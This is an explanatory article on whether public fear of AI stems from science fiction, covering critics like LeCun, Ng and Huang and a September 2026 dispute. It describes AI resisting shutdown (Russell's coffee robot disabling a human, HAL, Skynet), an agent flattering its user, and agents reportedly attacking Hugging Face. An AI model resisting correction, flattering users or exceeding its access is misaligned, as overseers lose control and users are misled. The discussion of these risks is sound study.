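# Is public fear of AI irrational? The claim that it comes from science fiction, and the case against that claim

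## What the charge says and what "irrational" can mean

Public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that computer systems able to do mental work will harm people by taking their jobs or escaping human control. A common reply is that the fear is irrational because it comes from science fiction. On October 12, 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a 2018 Turing Award winner, told journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover was only science fiction and that he opposed calls to slow the technology down (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

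He spoke after weeks of alarm about AI. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts both statements and is dismissive of both.

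The charge contains three claims: people fear AI because of films and novels, a fear with that cause does not rest on evidence, and such a fear should therefore carry little weight when governments make policy. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, comes close to asserting all three. On a podcast, he complained of a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world, which he thinks helps neither the public nor governments, and warned that "doomer messages" lead to policy (Landymore, *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*). ("Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) He added that critics say many sensible things. In September 2026 he called doomsday predictions irresponsible and not grounded in science, and urged governments to use existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang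 rejects AI doomsday fears*).

Each claim needs its own support. Research on audiences can test whether films make people afraid. Whether a fear that began in a cinema lacks evidence depends on what the person has learned since. A teenager who first saw hostile machines in a film may go on to study computer science for ten years. Whether a government should act depends on more than its citizens' reasons, because officials may have their own evidence, or may doubt that a law would work even against a real danger. For example, Steven Greenhut's newspaper column *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (R Street Institute, 2026) begins with people "steeped in dystopian movies" and also argues against new AI laws, but its case against the laws has little to do with movies. Greenhut argues that legislatures that struggle to fix the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles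 will hardly control systems that baffle their own builders, and that new rules would shield big companies from start-ups.

People in this dispute also use the words "science fiction" in two ways, to name a cause of people's views on AI and to call an idea far-fetched. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) uses them in the first way when it floats the idea that a person's position depends on how deeply they "internalized" *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, used them in the second way when he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that such talk does great harm once it dominates public debate. He blames naive young employees, businessmen and, in part, the press, but not films. LeCun's remark in Seoul is similar. He backed it by claiming that present AI is not clever enough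 to control humanity and that it improves gradually, field by field. Neither man's argument depends on whether films affect people's opinions of AI.

### Four meanings of "irrational"

Fear of flying shows how many things "irrational" can mean. Airliners crash so rarely that a passenger who believes her plane will probably go down believes something false, and people may call her irrational for that alone. They may instead mean that a belief is unjustified, held without good reason whether or not it is true. They may mean that an emotion is out of proportion to the danger. Or they may mean that a biased process produced the fear, one that would have pushed the person towards it whatever the facts were.

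A fear can fail one of these tests and pass another. A passenger who knows the accident statistics may still grip the armrest for the whole flight. His belief that flying is safe is true and justified, but his fear is out of proportion to the risk. Another passenger cancels her ticket because a normally reliable newspaper misprinted a figure and reported that the airline had had a dozen crashes. Her belief is false, but she had good grounds for it, and her worry fits what she read. A third refuses to fly with a small airline because he watched a disaster film the night before. If the airline does in fact skip its maintenance, his belief that it is dangerous is true but unjustified, because he learned nothing about that airline from the film.

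Being calm can also be irrational by the same tests. A passenger who trusts the badly maintained airline because his last five flights landed safely reasons no better than the man who watched the film.

Critics of AI fear use all four meanings and seldom specify which. Revell reports Huang's statement that there is a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, which disputes the truth of the belief. Such a dispute is hard to settle because many of the people Huang has in mind give odds instead of a prediction. Hubinger's estimate is slightly above 10 per cent, which still makes survival the likelier outcome, so humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove him wrong. The argument therefore tends to move from whether the belief is true to whether anyone has good reason to hold it.

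Jordan does this in his interview. He lays out the reasoning of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns of extinction, in steps: researchers have worked out how the brain learns, they can reproduce this in silicon, they can copy the result as often as they like, and the copies can pool what they learn until their abilities grow explosively. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He may be wrong, but he is objecting to Hinton's reasons, and a reader can judge that objection without knowing whether science fiction influenced Hinton.

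Whether a fear is proportionate is harder to judge, because it depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A one per cent chance of losing a child warrants more fear than a one per cent chance of losing a wallet. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can therefore still think strong concern fitting, and a critic has to argue about the size of the danger to show that the concern is excessive.

The claim that films cause the fear is a charge of bias. Huang thinks the fears are "far too influenced" by twentieth-century science fiction, according to a paraphrase in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*. A related charge is that people anthropomorphize AI, meaning they attribute human motives, feelings or traits to it. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that people who meet a machine that converses and flatters imagine a mind inside it,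 then project their own hopes and fears onto that mind. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories of AI with a will to survive reflect the people who tell them more than they reflect language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots. If either charge is correct, people have reason to re-examine their fear, but the danger could still be real.

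### What people mean by fear of AI

A person who says she fears AI may mean several things. She may expect to lose her job. She may worry that people will misuse AI, for example to commit fraud with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. She may fear for politics, because false information could mislead voters or a few companies could gain too much power. She may fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, or that AI will kill everyone.

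Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an American backlash that was mostly about tangible problems, such as jobs, deepfakes and power bills, until September 2026, when Coxon's resignation pushed extinction to the front. Some specialists in AI ethics regard that shift as a distraction. They have argued for years that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, including algorithmic discrimination and the surveillance of workers. Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* (2026) sets out their argument and accepts the concern for present harms, but denies that it is a reason to ignore future ones. It treats the question as how to divide attention, research money and regulators' time.

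The charge about science fiction applies to only some of these fears. People can worry about redundancy without seeing a film about killer robots, and even some who mock the fear of robots accept this. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* calls Irish workers' fear for their jobs "a reasonable concern" but mocks the idea that this amounts to Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films. When pollsters ask only whether people are "worried about AI", the answers combine all these fears, so they cannot show that the worry comes from science fiction.

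Loss of control and extinction are also different dangers, though people often treat them as the same. A system that its operators cannot stop might do limited damage before somebody disconnects it. And people could destroy themselves with AI that they fully control, for example by using it to design a disease. Some dangers fit none of the categories well. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, discusses a case from a CNN investigation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when an official caught the error. People had believed a wrong answer from a system that, as Thorne observes,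 was neither hostile nor out of control.

Three technical terms come up in discussions of the larger dangers. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The second category includes a world in which people survive but live forever under a tyranny they cannot overthrow. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental work. Writers often place an intermediate stage before it, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is a system that matches or surpasses the full range of human abilities.

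An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. It need not be malicious or conscious. Greenhut gives an example without using the word. He asked an AI agent about a dispute he was having, and it took his side and praised his patience. He quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who links such behaviour to developers' training these systems on human approval. Greenhut wanted sound advice, but the training had rewarded whatever pleased people.

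The fear of an AI takeover is that developers will build a superintelligence whose goals turn out to differ from ours and which has the means to achieve them. Thorne calls this a chain of large and unproven steps, since today's systems would have to become generally intelligent, develop independent goals and gain control over the physical world. People can take the danger seriously without thinking every step is certain, but they have to think the whole chain is likely enough to matter. Studying films can't settle whether it is, because that is a question about computers.

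### The films, and Asimov's name for the fear

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is the film critics name most readily. Skynet, a computer network that runs America's defences, turns against humanity and starts a nuclear war, and its machines hunt the survivors. By 2029 the human resistance under John Connor is close to winning. Skynet sends a robot with living skin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back to Los Angeles in 1984 to murder Connor's mother, Sarah, before she can have him. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese dies, Sarah crushes the robot in a factory press, and the film ends with her pregnant and the war still to come. The 1991 sequel explains why Skynet attacks. As Thorne retells it, the war begins when the operators try to shut the system down. In everyday use, the title refers to the whole series. Greenhut mistakenly places a second rogue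 system, Legion, in the 1984 film, but it comes from a 2019 sequel.

The other stock reference is HAL 9000, the talking computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL reports a fault that the two waking astronauts cannot find, and they agree in private to disconnect it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the other, Dave Bowman, back aboard on the grounds that he would endanger the mission. Bowman forces his way in and shuts HAL down. This is closer to misalignment than Skynet's war is, since HAL keeps to a mission that humans gave it. In *Cineplexity* (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, 2026), the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel sees in both the film and the present anxiety about AI builders with good intentions and consequences they did not foresee.

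People who mention these films are not always dismissing the fear. In the same broadcast, Scott Detrow treats *The Terminator* as a warning that people should have heeded, and he keeps thinking about it because of news of the growing use of AI in drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

The complaint that people fear thinking machines too readily is decades older than *The Terminator*, and it comes from science fiction itself. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing stories about robots around 1940, coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear of robots. The name refers to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which Victor Frankenstein creates a living being, abandons it in horror and dies after a long feud with it. In Asimov's stories, ordinary people expect robots to replace or rule them, even though every robot obeys built-in laws, the first of which forbids it to injure a human being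 or let one come to harm through inaction. The manufacturers try to calm the public and sometimes hide the truth because they think people would misunderstand it.

Asimov used the phrase to criticize the fear. He was tired of plots in which the creation destroys its creator, and wrote about robots as engineered products with safeguards. His phrase suits people who think today's public is making the same mistake. But Asimov's readers know the fear is misplaced because he put the safeguards into the robots himself, and whether real systems have safeguards that work is part of the dispute.

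There are three main explanations of the fear. Some people, including Huang and the computer scientist Andrew Ng in a 2026 statement, trace it to science fiction. Others think that people who gain from the fear stir it up. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, believes companies use the term "AI" itself to ask investors for money. Prospect combines the two explanations by accusing the industry of exploiting old stories about intelligent machines. A third group, which includes some government officials, regards the fear as a reasonable response to uncertainty. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "incredibly worried" when an interviewer asked him about human extinction, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. The three groups disagree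 about whether an idea's origin in fiction counts against it, whether films make people afraid, which of the many fears of AI the public holds, whether people who know more about the technology fear it less, and whether AI systems have so far behaved in ways that support the fear.

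## The case that fear of AI comes from science fiction

Andrew Ng helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera. On September 17, 2026, he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science". According to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, he was "quite dismayed" by the wave of warnings that month. Ng accepts that AI brings real risks, including cyberattacks, and wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems". Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng's view has hardly changed since he presented it to a US Senate forum in December 2023. She adds that European lawmakers took the opposite view, listing loss of control in the same paragraph of their AI Act as cyberattacks and weapons.

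Huang used the phrase more broadly in July. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) quotes him calling it "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He then told policymakers that such a future was "science fiction". Because he included job losses, he seems to apply the phrase to any forecast he rejects. Asianet Newsable reports that Steve Eisman, an investor who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, told CNBC that "this whole Terminator thing is garbage".

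The philosopher Luciano Floridi expressed this view in 2016, before today's chatbots. *Should we be afraid of AI?* compares the future of AI to a dark room, where someone can panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. Floridi wanted people to turn on the light and "stop worrying about sci-fi scenarios". His example of furniture was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because Twitter users had filled it with Nazi slogans. But he also mentions the mathematician Irving John Good, whose worry about AI went into a film, which complicates the claim that films mislead the public. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer machines, and complained that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction. He later advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

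LeCun has continued to make this argument throughout 2026. In the spring he said that AI was not qualitatively different from earlier technological revolutions and that talk of doom had left some secondary-school pupils depressed (interview relayed in TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*). According to a Fortune headline on October 1, he has "zero concerns" about extinction and called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul, 박 reports, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

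LeCun's confidence comes partly from his low opinion of language models. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports on a lecture in Paris in which he said they were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He promotes a different design, JEPA, meant to learn how the physical world works. If that or some other design succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason for confidence, and LeCun would have to rely on his older argument that even a very intelligent machine would have no reason to turn on us.

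### Projecting human drives onto machines

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made that argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They start with stories about computers like HAL and Skynet. In such stories, they write, any sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling over humans. They ask why a computer would want to rule over humans.

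They begin their answer by defining intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense helps its owner reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal, just as being brilliant at chess doesn't make a player want to run the chess club.

Zador and LeCun then explain why people think otherwise. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, so even the simplest organisms have survival instincts. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people associate intelligence with the urge to dominate. Zador and LeCun argue that other intelligent animals show that one can exist without the other. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight,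 usually over mates, so the two scientists infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The last step in the argument is that AI never went through natural selection. It had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. On this account, anyone who expects a takeover wrongly assumes that what is true of primates is true of all minds. Zador and LeCun still expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and they can imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but they write that the robots would remain under human command.

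Jerry Kaplan had reached a similar conclusion in *AI's PR Problem* (2017). He thought that the name "artificial intelligence" leads people to imagine a rival, and suggested "anthropic computing" instead. Robots are not coming for us, he wrote, because "there is no 'they'". His example was a self-driving car, which would not sign up with Uber to earn petrol money unless its owner told it to. Kaplan also argued that AI's famous successes came from a collection of unrelated tools, so they did not show that machines were becoming more intelligent in general. That argument is weaker now that a single language model can write software, translate and discuss a medical scan.

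Projection explains well why the plot of *The Terminator* feels natural to an audience, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. People who fear AI can accept nearly all of the argument's premises. They agree that intelligence can serve any goal, and they worry about what a very capable machine would do to achieve an ordinary goal.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known proponent of this reply. It relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. A goal is instrumental if the system pursues it as a means to something else. People who want to become surgeons, buy a house or see Peru all have a reason to earn money, even if they don't care about money for its own sake. Russell argues that a machine likewise has a reason to stay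 switched on, even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off.

Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. He models it as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions to maximize its expected total reward. The robot gets one point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. With probability *p*, a nearby human will switch it off before it finishes. If the robot ignores the human, it gets 1 − *p* points on average, which is 0.99 when *p* is one in a hundred. If it can first press a button that disables the human, it gets the full point, so pressing the button is better for any *p* above zero. Russell emphasized that he had put in "no hatred, no desire for power" and no instinct for survival.

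Russell gave the example in a Facebook discussion of Zador and LeCun's article, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous for a robot too, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In some cases that danger would be enough to deter the robot. If pressing the button carries a five per cent risk that someone destroys the robot, it earns 0.95 on average, less than the 0.99 it gets by leaving the human alone. But a robot capable enough to bring that risk below one per cent would again do better by pressing the button. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and spare the human. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

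LeCun said that he understood instrumental convergence and thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He listed five protections:

1. The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Designers would put safety terms in its objective from the start.
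3. They would keep a way to add new terms when it misbehaved.
4. Any machine is open to physical attack, as a virus far less intelligent than a person can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

In the coffee example, a safety term could be a penalty of 100 points for harming a human. Pressing the button would then leave the robot with −99 points, so it would never press it. LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. That is true, he said, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

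Russell answered that people already build machines with the wrong goals, and he took his example from LeCun's employer, Facebook. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, which Russell took as proof that a company had put a bad objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because the company noticed the side effects and corrected them. He thought everyone could agree that designers must be able to update a machine's objective, since nobody foresees all the effects of a fixed set of incentives. He denied there was a high risk of accidentally building a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

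The central question is whether people would still be able to correct the AI. Instrumental convergence is relevant because a robot that cares only about coffee also has a reason to stop people from reprogramming it to fetch tea. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the participants might disagree partly about how much risk to accept, with LeCun and Zador willing to accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell unwilling to when humanity's survival was at stake. Bengio also observed that mistakes used to do limited, local damage because the agents making them were weak. Mistakes by stronger agents do more damage and leave less time to react.

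Russell's example shows that an argument for the danger need not assume human-like drives. He had made this point in 2016, when he and Allan Dafoe wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the risk need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness" and that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960. But the example concerns a machine that plans perfectly for one fixed reward, and it does not show that real systems will behave that way. LeCun objected in 2019 that until somebody had a design for an autonomous machine, people were "arguing about the sex of angels". He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since engineers trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task without consulting any objective.

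AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun blames the people who ran the agents in poorly isolated environments, and says the agents did what their makers designed them to do. This fits his view that such failures are engineering faults. It fits less well with his remark about brakes, since by his own account a leading company had failed to isolate its agents properly. He acknowledged in 2019 that there would be mistakes, as there were with early jetliners. Bengio has become more worried. In May 2026 he warned of human extinction within ten years by machines with their own "preservation goals", according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

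### Vivid stories and the sense of risk

People who don't believe machines have human drives can still misjudge the risk from AI through the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one experiment, they asked people whether K is more often the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, because words like "kitchen" are easier to recall than words like "ask", but K is more common in third place.

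Ng used the idea in his 2023 testimony, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He quoted Kahneman's example of a tsunami hitting California. When people are asked how likely that is, they picture it and guess too high. Ng wasn't surprised that many people, including some AI scientists, overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe in the same way. He didn't mention films, but *Skynet on the Brain*, by the pseudonymous essayist djhdcj, does. It argues that few images come to mind more easily than a metal skeleton walking through fire. The essay grants that AI has real risks and that some researchers fear it for reasons unrelated to cinema, but claims that the imagery and urgency of the public alarm come from fiction, and that the public therefore fears the wrong things.

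A film's plot can mislead in a second way. Each detail added to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, since more things have to happen. Yet a detailed story often feels more likely than a bare statement, because the details explain one another. Psychologists call this the *conjunction effect*. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and another group to estimate the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's question already included floods caused by a California earthquake.

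*The Terminator* has the same structure. Suppose a viewer thinks the story requires five events: a government builds a Skynet, puts it in charge of weapons, loses control of it, and fails to shut it down, and then Skynet starts a war. If she gives each event an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, each seems likely, but multiplying the chances gives only about a 33 per cent chance of all five. If each event has a 50 per cent chance, the result falls to about 3 per cent. Someone who judges the whole story by how plausible each scene feels will greatly overestimate its probability.

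Ng tried to correct for this by multiplying the probabilities of three steps by which, in his illustration, an AI system causes human extinction within 100 years. He put the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity below 0.1 per cent. He put the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it below 1 per cent, and used the same limit for the chance that the rogue system acquires the ability to kill everyone. Multiplying the three limits gives one in 10 million. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the true risk to be "vanishingly small".

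Multiplying probabilities is a better method than relying on memories of a film, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Raising each of Ng's three figures to 10 per cent gives one in a thousand, which is ten thousand times Ng's result. The second figure is especially doubtful. If a leading system went wrong because of a flaw in a training method that every company uses, the systems meant to catch it might share the flaw, which would make their failure more likely than one in a hundred. Ng also considered only one path to catastrophe, and a catastrophe that can happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them. Ten independent paths with a 2 per cent chance each give a combined chance of about 18 per cent. The conjunction effect is therefore a good reason to doubt the Skynet scenario, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could do great harm in some way that films have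 not shown.

Availability can also make people too calm. If they judge danger by the examples they remember, they will underrate events that have never happened. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied Americans living on flood plains in the early 1960s, found that people tended to prepare for floods like those they had experienced and had trouble imagining worse ones. Ng told the Senate that people overweight very small probabilities. They often do when they read the odds in a description, but in experiments that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, people who had to learn the odds by trying out the options gave rare outcomes too little weight.

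Experts make this mistake too. Dafoe and Russell recall that on September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one anecdote, and physicists have also rightly dismissed many ideas.

The same person can make both errors. People should underrate the danger of an AI catastrophe because nobody remembers a real one, but also overrate it because almost everyone remembers one from fiction. We can't tell from psychology which effect is stronger, so a critic still needs an independent estimate of the danger. Ng's attempt shows how much such an estimate depends on who makes it.

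### Past alarms about technology

Critics who distrust such estimates can cite past fears of technology. Ng told the Senate that earlier general-purpose technologies had also raised worries that proved unjustified, and he recommended the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects such worries. djhdcj says the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines to protect their livelihoods, were wrong because machinery created new employment. The new jobs may have done little to help workers who had lost the old ones.

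Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, developed this idea into a theory in a 2013 law review article on *technopanics*, a critics' term for public alarm about a new technology that is out of proportion to its harm. One of his examples is the fear in the mid-2000s that sexual predators were using social networks such as MySpace to find children, which led to a bill in Congress to restrict those sites in schools and libraries. Thierer attributes such panics to older people's unease with what young people adopt, nostalgia, the news media's preference for bad news, and groups that benefit from alarm. He thinks people usually adapt, and that governments should prefer education and resilience to bans because a rule made in a panic can also block the technology's benefits.

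In 2020 Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, described a "Sisyphean cycle" of technology panics, named after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for ever. She begins with a 1941 study by an American paediatrician, who concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In the cycle, a new technology spreads among the young, adults grow worried, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start almost from nothing, as their predecessors did with the previous technology. Before they produce useful advice, another technology arrives and adults start worrying about that instead.

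Thierer and Orben give us reason to expect some alarm about any new technology, dangerous or not, so alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But Orben's main complaint is that research comes too late to guide policy, which is as much of a problem when the fear is correct. Her examples also mostly concern media and children, so we can learn little from them about a worry that comes partly from the engineers who build the technology.

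People cite *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, for the opposite lesson. Its 14 case studies describe hazards that officials did too little about despite warnings. Asbestos is the standard example. A British factory inspector reported its harmful effects in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. The harm from the failures in the volume ranges from hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to the collapse of fisheries, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The editors also looked for false alarms, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary, and found none strong enough to include.

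The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and addressed it in a second volume in 2013. A chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tested the common objection that governments following the precautionary principle will regulate many risks that don't exist. The principle holds that lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against a serious threat. They examined 88 cases that critics had called unfounded scares and judged only four to be false alarms. Dialogue Earth and The Nature Institute both report that count, and Dialogue Earth adds that there was scientific evidence of a real risk in about a third of the cases.

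Those figures leave more than half of the list in neither group, so they don't show that the other 84 alarms were justified. A critique published by Cambridge Network also objects that a case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken preventive action and the authors had high confidence that the risk was low. A scare that led to no regulation could not count, however baseless it was. The figure of four in 88 therefore measures how often claims of needless regulation met a strict test, not how often public fears of technology turn out to be wrong.

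Both sides chose their cases after learning how they ended. The Pessimists Archive collects worries that look foolish now, and the Agency's first volume collected warnings that officials should have heeded. Even if both collections are accurate, they don't show how often alarms are correct. To find that out, a researcher would have to list every serious alarm raised in some period, whatever its outcome, and count how many were correct. Even this would be hard, because a warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. For example, edie names the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, as a possible false alarm for future study. Little went wrong that January, but programmers had spent years repairing the software.

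Even a complete count would be a poor guide to extinction. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), Ng compares AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. That process works when people survive each failure and can study it. Every warning of human extinction that people can look back on has been wrong or premature, but this would be true however large the risk had been, because no one would be left to look back on a correct one.

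## The case that the fear is stirred up by people who gain from it

*The Terminator* is more than 40 years old, so the film alone can't explain why alarm about AI rose so sharply in September 2026. Some critics point instead to people who speak about AI today and gain from their listeners' fear. A warning can advertise a product by making it sound powerful. It can also persuade governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. And talk of extinction can draw attention away from harm that AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance and the poor treatment of workers.

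The claims about advertising and regulation are about the speakers' motives, whereas the claim about distraction is about an effect that even a completely sincere speaker could have.

### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 9 he announced his resignation on X. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his central claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. He expected people to call this publicity and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private.

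NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Evan Hubinger's reply. Besides giving his estimate of over 10 per cent, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system. Coxon agreed about present models, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction."

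The first dismissals came the next day. When reporters asked Donald Trump whether he was concerned about human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and that he worried about losing to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, whose resignation the company has since announced, told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The question is easy to misread as a comment on extinction.

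On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Financial Express, he argues that AI's abilities are advancing faster than safety measures, so developers should slow down, accept stronger tests and independent evaluation, and coordinate with one another and across borders. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

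Two days later Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience (Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He thought the alarm was politically useful to people who did not want the industry to succeed, and named "political people, and also China" (Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). He conceded that the country had to be "a little bit careful". HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* points out that his later posts attacked a picture of marching robots, which was not what Amodei or Altman had described.

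Huang was milder than Trump that day. He credited Coxon with "great courage" and said companies should pause if they felt they were out of control, but he rejected the prediction as unscientific.

Andrew Ng called the warnings science fiction and, in the same interview, a "wave of PR". He suspected that companies wanted publicity and influence over regulation. The investor Steve Eisman told CNBC that AI companies were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", according to Asianet Newsable.

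Huang gave his fullest answer on September 18, in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, where he made his "0% chance" remark. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes another passage, in which Huang said the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then added that he did not know what the motives were. He inferred a hidden motive from his belief that the warnings were false. Someone who doubts that belief therefore gets no new reason from Huang to suspect the people who gave the warnings.

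### Alarm as advertising

A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to investors. Critics accused OpenAI of this in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might misuse it to produce fake text. The announcement drew worldwide press coverage. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

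Much more money was at stake in 2026. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* mentions a suspicion that the alarm served to boost Anthropic before its planned sale of shares to the public. Eisman argued that if the companies really believed AI should slow down, they would postpone their share listings or fundraising, and he had heard of no company doing so (United Daily News, in Chinese).

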